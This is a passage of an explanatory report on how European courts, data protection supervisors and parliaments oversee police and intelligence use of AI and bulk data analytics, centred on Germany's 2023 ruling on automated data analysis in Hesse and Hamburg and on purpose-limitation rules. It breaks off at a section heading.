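# Oversight of police and intelligence agencies' use of large-scale AI analytics: the European record and its limits

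## Who oversees police and intelligence analytics in Europe, and under which law

Police forces and intelligence services in Europe hold very large stores of personal data, such as criminal records, witness statements, number-plate images, telephone records and the contents of seized phones. They search these stores with software that increasingly includes machine learning and language models. Bulk data analysis means using computers to analyse such stores when most of the data concern people under no suspicion.

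People whose data police and intelligence agencies analyse can do little to check that analysis themselves, because they rarely learn of it. Europol, the EU agency that supports national police forces chiefly by receiving and analysing their data, works under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/794* (2016). A person who asks Europol whether it holds data about her may receive only a notice that it has carried out the checks. Oversight therefore falls to courts, parliaments, specialised review bodies and data protection supervisors. Data protection supervisors are independent public authorities that check how others use personal data and can issue binding orders.

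### What the software does

Much of the software links records from different databases. For example, a burglary file might contain a mobile number that a traffic database lists for the keeper of a van, and a camera system might show the van's plate near two other burglaries. An officer could find this by querying each system in turn, but linking software finds it in one search and draws a chart of people, vehicles and addresses. The hard part is deciding whether two records concern the same person, since spellings vary and birth dates contain typing errors. Programs score how similar two entries are and merge those above a cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, they merge different people's records and attach one person's criminal history to another.

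The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, sets the EU's data protection rules for national police and criminal justice authorities. Its definition of "processing" includes the "alignment or combination" of data, so a police force that lawfully holds two databases still needs a legal basis for joining them.

Other software scores people, vehicles or payments and lists the highest scores first for an officer. Under the directive, this is profiling when the software evaluates personal aspects such as behaviour, location or movements. When the targets are rare, even an accurate program can flag far more innocent people than targets. Suppose a program scores a million travellers, of whom 100 are smugglers, and correctly classifies 99 percent of smugglers and 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 smugglers and 9,999 innocent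 people, so about one flag in a hundred is correct.

Police also use software to go through seized phones. One phone can hold hundreds of thousands of messages and pictures, far more than a detective can review. The programs extract text, transcribe speech, translate, sort images and retrieve passages on a subject. Many of the messages come from people whose only connection to the case is that they knew the phone's owner.

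The checks an overseer can make depend on how the program reaches its results. In a fixed search, a person writes the rule, for example "list every van that passed these three cameras on the same night". An inspector can read the rule, challenge it and run it again with the same result. In machine learning, developers give a program past examples, and the program adjusts numerical weights until its output fits them. Nobody wrote the resulting criterion, and an inspector learns more by measuring its errors on new cases than by reading the weights. Software that derives or changes its own criteria from data in this way is a self-learning system.

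A language model is a machine-learning system trained on enormous amounts of text. An officer can instruct it in ordinary words to summarise a case file, translate a chat or name everyone who seems to owe the suspect money. One model does all of these jobs, so its purpose is not fixed until someone types a request. The answer can change with the wording of the request, and a false answer can read as smoothly as a true one. When the model works as an agent, it also chooses and runs searches itself.

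### The layers of law

Several bodies of law apply at once, and the higher ones limit what the lower ones may permit.

- Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private life and correspondence, and allows a state to interfere only under a law and only as far as a democratic society needs.
- Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protect private and family life and, as a separate right, personal data.
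- The Law Enforcement Directive sets a minimum for national police and criminal justice authorities, which each member state writes into its own law and may exceed.
- The Europol Regulation, 2016/794, fixes what Europol may do with data and who supervises it.
- Regulation 2018/1725 governs EU bodies in general, with a separate Chapter IX for the "operational" data that Europol and similar agencies process in police and judicial cooperation.
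- National constitutions can demand more than EU law; Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derives from the Basic Law a right of individuals to decide over their own data, and tests police statutes against it.

The EU's AI Act adds rules on the software itself.

Parts of this framework are under revision. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the European Commission conceded that the rules for EU agencies are fragmented. Chapter IX does not apply to the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises EU bodies, but the founding act of Frontex, the border agency, has no provisions on how the EDPS should oversee the agency's operational data. The Commission wants to give the EDPS the same powers over all these agencies, modelled on those it has had over Europol since 2022.

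A companion proposal would replace the Europol Regulation. It would give Europol a cloud infrastructure and a shared data space in which national investigators could work on common cases, at an extra cost to the EU of about €1.05 billion, according to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation* (2026). The EDPS supports a stronger Europol but considers the proposed safeguards inadequate. Eunews' *Europol* (2026) reported that the text would let the agency process data on people with no established link to any investigation, for an extended and unspecified period. A coalition of campaigners criticised the proposal more strongly in EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026), and noted that this is the third Europol reform in six years. The Commission is aiming for a new mandate from 1 January 2028, according to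 Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes major overhaul of Europol*. Until Parliament and the Council agree, the 2016 regulation, as amended in 2022, stays in force.

### Why police and intelligence services fall under different rules

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Law Enforcement Directive has a corresponding national security exclusion. It does not apply to activity outside the scope of EU law, and Recital 14, which the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces, places national security activities and the agencies and units that deal with them outside that scope.

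If detectives search the contacts on a dead bomber's phone to find accomplices, national law has to meet the directive's standards and the data protection authority can intervene. If the domestic intelligence service searches the same contacts to assess a threat to the state, EU data protection law does not apply. The search is still subject to national law, including the constitution, and to the Convention, which has no exclusion for national security. The EU Court of Justice does, however, apply EU law when a state compels telephone operators to keep or hand over their customers' data, even if the aim is national security.

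*Surveillance by intelligence services* (2023), a survey by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), counted 18 different oversight frameworks among the 27 member states. The wave of reform that produced the directive strengthened data protection for most purposes, but the survey found that the national data protection laws passed in that wave, after 2016, mostly narrowed or removed data protection authorities' power over intelligence services. Greece took classified national security processing away from its authority. Lithuania did much the same in 2018, and its new Intelligence Ombudsman started work only in 2022. Belgium gave the task to its existing intelligence review committee. Luxembourg, by contrast, gave its data protection commission substantial powers over the State Intelligence Service.

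### Who oversees whom

The table shows the main overseers. "Before" means before the agency starts the processing or the surveillance measure.

| Overseer | Whom it oversees | When it acts | Can it bind the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS | Europol and other EU bodies | Before, during and after | Yes: orders, bans on processing, fines |
| National data protection authorities | National police; intelligence services in some states | Before, during and after | Yes for police, with the powers national law grants; often weakly or not at all for intelligence services |
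| Specialised intelligence reviewers | Intelligence services | Depends on the country | Some can block or stop surveillance; others only report |
| Parliamentary committees | Intelligence services; Europol, through a joint group | Mostly after | Rarely |
| National courts | Police and intelligence services | Before, when a measure needs a warrant; after, when someone sues | Yes |
| EU Court of Justice | EU bodies directly; national authorities through questions from national courts | After | Yes, within the scope of EU law |
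| European Court of Human Rights | The states that are party to the Convention | After, normally once national remedies have failed | It binds the state, which must then change the agency's law or practice |

The EDPS has the strongest formal powers. Its staff can demand all the personal data they need from Europol and enter Europol's premises. It can order Europol to erase data and can ban a processing operation, which Europol's *External Supervision by the EDPS* calls "the right to pull the plug". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/991* (2022) added powers to order compliance by a deadline, suspend data flows and fine Europol for defying an order.

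The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has less power to act before processing begins. Europol must seek its view before starting a new high-risk kind of processing (prior consultation), but may begin if the EDPS misses the deadline for written advice. In urgent cases, where the processing matters greatly to Europol's tasks and the threat is immediate, Europol may begin before the deadline and adjust the processing afterwards.

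Europol's data come largely from national police, so responsibility for a single file is divided. The sending state is responsible for the accuracy of the data and the legality of the transfer, and Europol for what it does with the data. The national authority supervises the sender, and the EDPS supervises Europol. In cases about data from member states, the EDPS must first consult the national authorities, which have between one and three months to reply. If it intends to depart from their position, it must give reasons and refer the matter to the European Data Protection Board, on which the authorities sit. Two supervisors may catch problems that one would miss, but the arrangement is slow, and each can assume that the other has checked.

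Formal powers vary most among the bodies that review intelligence agencies. The Dutch Investigatory Powers Commission checks a minister's authorisation in advance, and surveillance cannot go ahead if the commission finds it unlawful. Finland's Intelligence Ombudsman can halt unlawful surveillance and can temporarily stop even a technique that a court has approved. Czechia legislated for an independent control body from 2018, but FRA found that the body had still not begun work by 2023 because the legal requirements for its members were so strict. Members had to hold top secret clearance, have no connection to the services and be over 40.

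Parliaments mostly monitor and question the agencies. All member states except Ireland and Malta have some parliamentary oversight of intelligence services. Europol is scrutinised by a Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group, made up of members of the European and national parliaments. The group receives yearly figures, including the number of investigations in which Europol processed data on people outside its permitted categories, and the EDPS must appear before it at least once a year. The group's recommendations do not bind Europol. Parliamentary oversight can still have a large political effect. FRA attributes Austria's decision to abolish and replace its intelligence service in 2021 mainly to a parliamentary inquiry.

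The European Court of Human Rights also reviews whether oversight bodies are adequate. In *Ekimdzhiev v. Bulgaria* (2022) it criticised a parliamentary committee whose members needed no legal training and which could not order a remedy in a specific case. In *Hüttl v. Hungary*, the same year, it found a violation of the Convention because the data protection authority could send its questions to the responsible minister and rely on the answers, which left it dependent on the executive for its facts.

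The EU Court of Justice hears challenges to decisions by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), but the EDPS has little standing there against the legislature. In 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to sort or erase a large body of data. Some months later, legislators changed the regulation so that Europol could, under certain conditions, keep processing data it already held. The EDPS sued, but in November 2026 the court refused to hear the case, ruling that the EDPS must show that a law directly affects its own legal position. *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (Alexandersson 2026), a hostile commentary, concludes that the judgment makes the supervisor meaningless, but concedes that the court did not find the amendment itself lawful. The EDPS keeps all its powers over Europol, so "meaningless" is too strong, but it cannot defend an order in court against a law that undoes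 the order unless it shows that the law directly affects its own legal position.

### The principles an overseer applies

Overseers apply much the same tests, which the directive sets out for police. The first is necessity. Processing is lawful only to the extent that a police task requires it, and a method fails the test if a less intrusive one would do. For example, detectives who can get a driver's name from the vehicle register do not need to run every face on the city's cameras through a matching program.

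A necessary measure must also be proportionate, so the overseer weighs what the analysis would achieve against what it does to the people in the data. Searching the movements of 200,000 phones to find a bicycle thief would be disproportionate even if there were no other way to find the thief, but the same search might be proportionate if it were for an abducted child.

Under the directive's purpose limitation rule, police may use data for a purpose other than the one they collected it for only if the law specifically authorises the new purpose and the new use is necessary and proportionate. For example, if a witness to a stabbing leaves her number so that detectives can call her back, adding it to a map of local drug networks is a new purpose. The rule's effect depends largely on how narrowly the law defines the original purpose, because almost any police use would fall within a purpose as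 broad as "fighting crime".

Data minimisation requires data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" for the purpose of the processing. In a fraud case, for example, officers who copy a suspect's phone should take the payment records and leave the family's medical photographs. The principle is hard to apply to bulk data analysis. Police argue, with some reason, that in a search for unknown links nobody can tell which records are relevant until the search has run. An overseer who accepts that argument without limit can no longer use the principle to exclude any data.

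Storage limitation restricts how long an agency may keep data in a form that identifies people. A force that photographs every number plate on a bridge should delete the photographs that match no inquiry after a short fixed period. The directive lets states choose between setting a date to erase data and periodically reviewing whether the police still need them, and the police can keep the data after every review. Under the directive, police should also distinguish between suspects, convicted people, victims and others such as witnesses, but only "as far as possible". Unsorted data are hard to test against any of these principles, because an overseer cannot judge whether the police need a record without knowing whom it concerns.

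The tasks of oversight come in a rough order. Before anyone runs an analysis, a legislature or court has to settle how serious and how concrete a threat must be to justify it. Then someone must decide which databases the software may join, and whether officers may use self-learning systems or only search rules written by people. Once data are in the system, the agency needs a date by which it must sort or erase them. Inspectors later test the software and read the logs, which are protected records of who searched which data and when. If they find a breach, they have to issue an order that the agency obeys and that stays in force when the law next changes. The tasks are the same for intelligence services, but a different body often carries them out, with fewer powers.

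## Setting the legal threshold for running an analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out a legal threshold for police data analysis on 16 February 2023. Its judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), dealt with section 25a of the Hesse state police act and section 49 of the Hamburg state police data act. Both sections let officers link separate police databases and search them together, which German law calls automated data analysis.

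Each section contained two powers. One allowed an analysis to avert a danger to certain protected interests. The other allowed a precautionary analysis to prevent serious crimes listed in the Code of Criminal Procedure, even if no danger had yet arisen. The court reviewed only the precautionary power and found it unconstitutional in both Länder.

### What Hesse's police were doing

Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the US company Palantir, in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state did not pass section 25a, the law covering this use, until a year later.

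The platform drew automatically on three core databases. POLAS holds law enforcement data, and CRIME-ST stores data for future investigations. ComVor, the case management system, is the broadest. Police use it to record complaints, investigation reports and traffic accidents, so it names witnesses, people who reported a crime and people who were in a crash. Officers could also search the contents of seized phones, internal police messages and telephone traffic data, including radio cell queries, which list the phones that connected to a particular mast. The federal data protection commissioner told the Federal Constitutional Court that a single radio cell query produces about 100,000 pieces of data.

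In practice, the platform had no direct connection to the internet and used no data from the domestic intelligence services. Officers also had to request data from other Länder case by case. Section 25a contained none of these limits.

At the hearing in December 2022, Hesse's interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to the platform and that police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. About 12,000 of these fell under the precautionary power and 2,000 under the danger power. These figures do not show how many crimes the analyses prevented. Hamburg had modelled its 2019 law on Hesse's but had never applied it.

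### From interference to threshold

In German constitutional law, an interference is a state act that restricts a basic right and needs a justification. The right in this case was informational self-determination, a person's right to control her own data. The Federal Constitutional Court first held that an analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose data it processes. This includes a witness whose record the software checks and discards, although the interference is less severe because the check takes seconds and has no consequences for her.

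Hesse's law presupposed that the police had already collected the data lawfully. Reuse of such data is governed by the principle of purpose limitation, which includes a test for changes of purpose. The court considered that principle too weak on its own. It dates from a time when people did most of the linking by hand, so police could find out only what they had time to look for. The software is meant to remove that limit, and it can assemble profiles of a person's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could put together manually. The court accepted this aim as legitimate but concluded that the analysis can interfere with rights beyond the original collection and needs its own justification.

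The more severe the interference, the stronger that justification must be. Severity depends mainly on the data and the methods, both of which the legislature controls. It rises with the amount of data and the share that concerns people under no suspicion, and falls if the law, for example, excludes phone-tapping records or requires officers to add each file by hand. Looking up a known name is a mild interference, while searching for statistical anomalies without any starting point in a case is severe, as is having software rate how dangerous a person is. Self-learning systems can increase the severity further.

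The threshold then rises with the severity. The court described several combinations:

| What the law permits | What must be at stake | What officers must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Severe analysis, with few limits on data or methods | A particularly weighty interest: life, limb, liberty, the security of the state, or infrastructure vital to society | Facts that show an identifiable danger |
| Less severe analysis, for a wider range of crimes | An interest of considerable weight | Facts that show an identifiable danger |
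| Less severe analysis, at an earlier stage | A particularly weighty interest | Something short of an identifiable danger |
| Analysis that reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand, only faster | Whatever purpose limitation allows for the data | Purpose limitation may be enough, but never a search without any grounds |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts, and general experience of how criminals behave is not enough. The facts must show at least what kind of incident may occur and that it will occur within a foreseeable time. They must also point to particular people, and police must know enough about them to aim the measure at them and largely confine it to them. Police need not yet be able to foresee exactly how the harm would come about.

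Hesse argued that its officers applied the law more narrowly than its wording allowed, running a precautionary analysis only if facts suggested that someone had already committed a listed crime and that similar crimes would follow. The hearing showed that this test was loose, because for some types of crime police assumed in every case that more offences would follow. The ministry also treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every analysis. It considered nobody in the case management system "uninvolved", because having any record there made a person involved.

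The court would not have accepted stricter practice in place of a stricter law. It measures severity by what the statute allows, not by what police currently do or intend, or by what the software can currently do. This makes the test unusually practical for overseers, who can apply it to a bill without seeing the software and need not repeat it when the supplier adds a feature. Both laws were severe by this measure because they set almost no limits on data or methods, and so would let police build comprehensive profiles of people and groups "with a single click".

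Hamburg's legislature had tried to narrow its law by replacing "data analysis" in the draft with "data interpretation", to signal that the software would not evaluate content by itself. The court saw no significant difference between the two terms. A legislature that wants to justify a lower threshold by limiting the methods used has to spell out those limits in the law.

The legislature must also set the essential limits itself. The statute must state, for instance, which databases may feed the platform, or at least provide criteria for choosing them, and how far data may be fed in automatically. Police may settle technical details, but only if they document and publish their rules. The court reasoned that secrecy keeps most cases out of the courts, so judges get few chances to give vague wording a precise meaning. For similar reasons, it called written explanations essential. Officers must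 record in each case why they are using particular datasets to prevent particular crimes, so that a data protection officer can later check whether they met the threshold.

### One search under two laws

Suppose two masked men with pistols rob a filling station near Kassel, in Hesse. A witness remembers a dark estate car and the last three characters of its number plate. To stop the next robbery, detectives want to search police data for matching cars and the people connected with them.

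They could have done so on thin grounds under the old section 25a. Armed robbery is a listed crime, and the detectives could have reasoned that such robbers usually strike again. The statute would not have confined the search to particular databases. The software could have gone from each car to its drivers, then to their telephone contacts, and then to those contacts' old cases. A woman who had once reported a scratched bumper on a similar car might have ended up on the detectives' list.

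Because the law set no real limits, the search counts as severe under the court's test and requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. Armed robbers endanger lives, so the interest is weighty enough. The detectives know what kind of incident to expect, but their belief that it will happen soon rests only on general experience, and no fact points to a particular person. The threshold is not met, and the power was unconstitutional because the statute would have allowed the search anyway.

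More specific facts would change the result. Suppose there have been three robberies on successive Fridays, and a caller names a man who is looking for a driver for the coming Friday. These facts identify a kind of incident, a time and a person. A statute that required such facts could let police run even a severely intrusive analysis aimed at that man and his accomplices.

The first version of the facts, with a single robbery and no name, could also arise under a narrow law. In this example, the law permits analysis only to prevent violent robberies and crimes of similar seriousness. It covers records that Hesse's police collected about suspects in such cases and their close contacts. Officers must use search terms from the case, and the software may run only one round of matching, without rating people or using self-learning. The detectives enter the car type and partial plate and get back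 a short list of vehicles.

This is a much milder interference. Because lives are at stake, the law can set a threshold below an identifiable danger. It might require facts showing that one such robbery has taken place and signs in that case that another will follow. The Federal Constitutional Court said that Hesse's working practice could serve as a starting point for such a threshold, though it did not decide the details.

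The drawback of the narrow law is that the search misses the driver if he has never been a suspect and his car appears only in an accident report. Under the judgment, a legislature can let police search a small store of data early or a large one late, but it cannot let them search everything early.

### The orders, and the questions left open

The court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void, which cost Hamburg's police nothing, since they had never used it. It treated Hesse differently because the platform was in daily use. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), its own summary of the ruling, explains that it preferred a temporary arrangement because the power might matter greatly to police work there. Hesse could keep using the power until it passed a new law, and until 30 September 2023 at the latest, on these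 conditions:

- Specific facts had to support a suspicion that someone had committed a particularly serious crime from a shorter list in the Code of Criminal Procedure.
- The circumstances of that case had to make similar crimes likely, and those crimes had to endanger life, limb or the security of the state.
- Officers had to confirm in writing that these requirements were met and that the data they used were suitable for preventing the expected crime.
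- Officers could not use information from phone tapping, telephone traffic data, bugged homes, remote searches of computers, long-term observation, undercover investigators, informants or similarly intrusive measures.

The detectives in the Kassel example could have met these conditions if something about the robbery itself suggested it was part of a series. They would not have needed a named suspect, so in that respect the conditions were looser than a requirement to show an identifiable danger. The court stressed that the conditions did not dictate the content of the new law.

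The court did not review several important matters because the complainants had not shown clearly enough how their rights might be violated. The danger power, used in 2,000 cases a year, stayed in force. The court did not decide whether the two laws protected sufficiently weighty interests, or whether their rules on transparency and legal protection were adequate. It also did not examine whether the existing procedural safeguards suffice for complex data matching and self-learning systems. The judgment is therefore not an approval of the safeguards around police AI.

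The court left open another question that matters more to anyone drafting a law. It said it did not need to decide whether a legislature that adopts the strict threshold, allowing analysis only where there is an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, must also limit the data and the methods. Until the court decides this, a legislature can argue that a high threshold frees it from writing any other limits, and an overseer cannot be sure that the argument is wrong.

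### What legislatures did next

Hesse and Hamburg revised their laws after the judgment, and Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of federal and Land legislation that followed. As in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies, the court had asked for improvements rather than forbidding the instrument. Legislatures that had not yet created such a power could read the judgment as confirmation that they were allowed to.

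Hesse's new section 25a dates from 2023. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin organisation that brings test cases on basic rights, had backed the complaints that led to the judgment, and it considers the new version inadequate too. In *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, GFF objects that the legislature left essential rules to the police, which the court had ruled out for precautionary analysis. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers and security researchers, raised related points in its opinion to the court on the new law. That opinion, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), discusses how open-ended the permitted methods are, how vague the wording is and whether anyone can audit the system.

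Bavaria gave its police the power in Article 61a of its Police Tasks Act. Its platform, VeRA, also runs on Gotham, and according to GFF the Bavarian police used it for at least a year without a legal basis. North Rhine-Westphalia already had its own Gotham platform and law before the judgment, and it rewrote the law extensively in late 2025. According to netzpolitik.org's running coverage, *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, the state's data protection commissioner has since questioned in her activity report whether the new version is lawful.

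The same coverage describes the spread to other Länder. In Baden-Württemberg, a coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats approved automated data analysis under a law with an "experimentation clause" that opens police data to commercial companies. Saxony's parliament has approved a similar power. In Saxony-Anhalt, the interior committee approved a bill unchanged after experts told it that the bill disregarded the court's requirements. Thuringia has a draft, which the Left party may be able to block. Berlin has passed its law, and the Left and the Greens have asked the city's constitutional court to review it.

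The federal government also wants automated data analysis for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. The idea had already appeared in an earlier interior ministry draft that had drawn attention for other reasons, according to Verfassungsblog's *Welche Daten?* (2024). By the time the current bills had their first reading in July 2026, more than 167,000 people had signed a petition against them (Baack, *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*, 2026). In September the interior committee heard experts on three government bills, and their views ranged from approval to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026). On 20 October the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still referred to them as planned powers. Parliament passed a different bill that autumn,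 a reform of the Federal Police Act, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

The federal plans also extend analysis from preventing crimes to prosecuting them. The 2023 judgment concerned prevention, and the court noted that Hesse's police could not use section 25a for prosecution because they had no statutory basis for it. New sections 98d and 98e of the Code of Criminal Procedure would supply one. The threshold for prosecution has to be a degree of suspicion about a past crime, since there may be no future danger to identify. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) considers the proposed thresholds too low and criticises the lack of judicial approval.

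### The complaints now before the court

Two constitutional complaints are pending, both from GFF. The first, from June 2024, challenges Hesse's new section 25a, and the court has sent it to the other parties for comment. In that complaint, *Verfassungsbeschwerdeschrift HSOG*, GFF argues that the legislature did not reduce the severity of the interference. The second, from July 2025, challenges Bavaria's Article 61a. In *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (1 December 2026), Constanze Kurz of netzpolitik.org described Hesse's law as once again before the court. Four Länder use Palantir's software for automated data analysis.

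GFF filed a complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia in October 2022. The Land changed the law about three years later, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear the case, without ruling on its substance. Police there may still use Gotham, and anyone who thinks the new law is also unconstitutional has to file a new complaint. A legislature can keep a court from ever ruling on a law by amending it often enough, though this amendment may well have been an honest attempt to comply with the 2023 judgment.

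The court received 4,722 constitutional complaints in 2025 and accepts only a small share. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at GFF, explains in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* that complainants can challenge these police laws without first going through the lower courts because the measures are secret, and a person might never learn that police had analysed her data. A complainant must instead show that she is more likely than others to be affected.

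Litigation also takes years, during which police keep using the software. Hesse passed its first law in 2018, and police used the power thousands of times a year before the judgment came in 2023. The second round of litigation has lasted more than two years. Hesse's police have worked under a disputed statute throughout, except during the months when the interim conditions applied.

### The police case and the critics' case

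Supporters of the software point to crimes that police failed to connect. The official explanation of Hesse's first law cited the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people in several German states between 2000 and 2007 without police tracing the killings to it. Hesse argued that its databases had developed separately, each with its own purposes, users and types of data, and that police missed clues to coming crimes that were spread across them. Its government added that investigators of terrorism and organised crime now have to search ever larger and more varied data, and cannot do so by conventional means in the time available. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the analysis can produce knowledge that less intrusive methods would not produce equally well.

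Detectives' representatives concluded that the Länder should legislate quickly. Peglow, chair of the detectives' union BDK, complained that officers fighting criminal and terrorist networks were working as they had 20 years earlier, while crime moved online. ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) says the software helped solve murders and child abuse cases.

Such successes are a good reason to have the tool, but they are little help in deciding where the threshold should lie. A murder investigation starts from specific facts, so a strict threshold need not prevent the police from using the tool. The NSU example also gives only limited support to Hesse's law, because the murders were spread across the country, while hessenDATA drew automatically only on Hesse's own databases. Better information exchange between Länder would have addressed the failures in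 the NSU case more directly than a power to search every witness and accident record in a single Land.

Critics say that legislatures repeatedly pass a broad power, wait for the court to find the limit, and then copy that limit into the next version of the law, using the judgment as a drafting guide. The long series of decisions that Bäuerle counts fits this description. In the legislatures' defence, the court set out the options in great detail so that they could choose among them, and legislatures that follow the judgment closely are doing what they should.

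The better-founded complaint is that legislatures follow the court selectively. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, point out that the court explained at length how to make an analysis less intrusive, above all by choosing which databases go into it. They find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of this guidance. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, similarly criticises the federal bills for letting officers search too wide a range of data. She also finds that the bills leave questions of discrimination, human control and legal protection unanswered.

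Before officers can search several databases together, the data must be combined, and the systems now in use do this in a permanent pool that includes data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, regards this pooling as a serious interference even before anyone runs a search. He considers the laws unconstitutional because they set neither a threshold for adding data to the pool nor a time limit for keeping them there. If he is right, a threshold for searches, however well designed, cannot prevent the interference that most people in the data have already suffered through pooling.

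## Deciding which data may be combined

A legal threshold determines when officers may run an analysis, and purpose limitation is the main rule governing which records the analysis may cover. For each record on the platform, someone has to establish why police collected it and whether the planned search serves that purpose or a different one.

### Same purpose, new purpose

In its 2023 judgment on the laws of Hesse and Hamburg, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court described in detail what purpose limitation requires. It did not rule on whether the two laws met those requirements, because the complainants had not properly raised the point.

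The statute under which police collect data sets the data's purpose. A later use stays within that purpose if the same authority uses the data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests. Police then do not need a new suspicion or danger to justify the use, so a detective may, for example, treat an old statement as a lead in a new case. In the court's view, this does not encourage speculative searches, because the task and the protected interests stay the same.

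Any other use is a change of purpose and needs its own basis in statute. For data that police obtained by intrusive means, the court applies the hypothetical re-collection test. Under this test, police may use the data for a new purpose only if the constitution would let them collect it again for that purpose by comparably intrusive methods. If detectives tap a phone in a murder inquiry and hear the speaker say he stole a bicycle, they may not use the recording to investigate the theft, because they could not have tapped the phone for that. They may use it if they hear him plan another killing.

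The test is looser than its name suggests, because it compares the weight of the two purposes and does not require police to meet the original threshold again. The data need only give a specific basis for investigating a comparably serious crime, or for averting a danger, expected at least in the medium term, to comparably important interests.

Data that one authority receives from another always count as reused for a new purpose, even if both are police forces. A platform that draws on several forces' records therefore constantly reuses data for new purposes.

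The rules are stricter for the most sensitive data:

| How police obtained the data | Reuse for the same purpose | Reuse for a new purpose | Precautionary analysis, before any identifiable danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugging a home, or secretly searching a computer from a distance | Only with an acute danger, or at least an identifiable one | The same | Forbidden, and the statute must say so |
| Other serious intrusions, such as intercepting communications | Allowed as a lead | Hypothetical re-collection test | Only if the data give a specific basis for averting an impending danger to comparably weighty interests |
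| Mild measures, such as asking a witness for her number | Allowed as a lead | Needs a statutory basis, but the re-collection test rarely stands in the way | Depends mostly on how the statute limits the data |

Before running an analysis, police must label data obtained through serious intrusions or separate it from other data. The court ruled out checking the origin of a result afterwards, because officers would already have seen the result.

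### One phone number, three searches

Suppose a woman in Marburg, Hesse, sees a man climb out of her neighbour's window. She gives detectives her mobile number so that they can call her back, and the number goes into the burglary file. If Hesse's general rules on purpose limitation apply to that file, the police may use the data for a different purpose only if the data provide a specific basis for further investigation.

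Three weeks later, burglars break into a house in the next street. A detective from the same force searches the burglary files for witnesses who described a similar man, finds the woman's number and calls her. The authority, task and type of crime are the same, so this is reuse for the same purpose. The detective needs no grounds beyond the investigation itself.

The following spring, a child disappears. Police find a phone that the suspected abductor threw away, and one of the last numbers he dialled is the woman's. An officer searches all the force's files for it. The purpose has changed to averting a danger to life. Police could lawfully ask for the number again to save a child, and its appearance on the phone is a specific reason to look into it. The search therefore passes the test, even though the man may have called her only to answer an advertisement for a used pram.

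In the third search, an analyst looking for unknown organised crime networks has the software list every phone number that appears in more than three files. The woman's number is on the list because she has also reported a stolen bicycle, witnessed a car accident and complained about noise. Organised crime is serious enough to justify asking someone for a phone number, so the re-collection question does not rule out the search. The search still fails because her number gives no specific basis for any investigation.

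In both cases of changed purpose, asking whether police could collect the number again made no difference to the result, because asking someone for a number is such a mild measure that police could do it for almost any reason. The test protects data in proportion to how intrusively police obtained them, so it gives strong protection to a suspect's tapped calls and little to details that a helpful neighbour volunteered. The neighbour's protection comes almost entirely from the requirement of a specific basis.

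### Why case management systems are the hard case

Hesse's case management system, which fed the platform automatically, held large amounts of data on victims, witnesses and people who reported crimes. The law did not make clear whether purpose limitation applied to these data.

An exception in Hesse's police act could be read as exempting case management data from the general rules. The state and federal data protection commissioners both assumed this reading in their written statements, but at the hearing the state commissioner and the interior ministry agreed that the rules applied. Hamburg's lawyer suggested that Hamburg's analysis power might be exempt from purpose limitation from the outset. The court did not find this reading unreasonable, given how hard it is to check the purpose of every item in software designed to merge data.

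Even if the rules had applied, they would have made little practical difference. The court asked the ministry how police could ensure that a given item in the system provided a specific basis for further investigation. The ministry answered that, from a criminological perspective, one could never rule out that an item would matter for preventing serious crime. That reasoning would allow the third search in the example too, and it would exclude no records, because police could never be sure a record was useless.

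The ministry had a practical reason for wanting these data. The case management system contains entries too recent to be in any other police system, and officers trying to stop a series of robberies need last night's reports. But police have had the least time to sort these newest reports.

Berlin's legislators took another approach in their 2025 police bill, which barred case management data on uninvolved people from the analysis and expressly counted victims and witnesses as uninvolved unless facts linked them to crimes or offenders. In his expert opinion on the bill, *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, Botta welcomed this exclusion but found the rest of the data rules too generous. The bill allowed the analysis to include telecommunications data, data from seized items and the results of targeted queries in state registers, such as the weapons register. It did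 not exclude data that intelligence services had passed to the police, and it had no blanket exclusion for what police had learned from bugged homes and undercover officers.

The exclusion also requires someone to decide who is uninvolved, and to revise that decision as a case develops. A man who reports a fire, for example, may be a witness at first and later become a suspect. Europol has had great difficulty sorting people into such categories.

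### The pool that exists before any search

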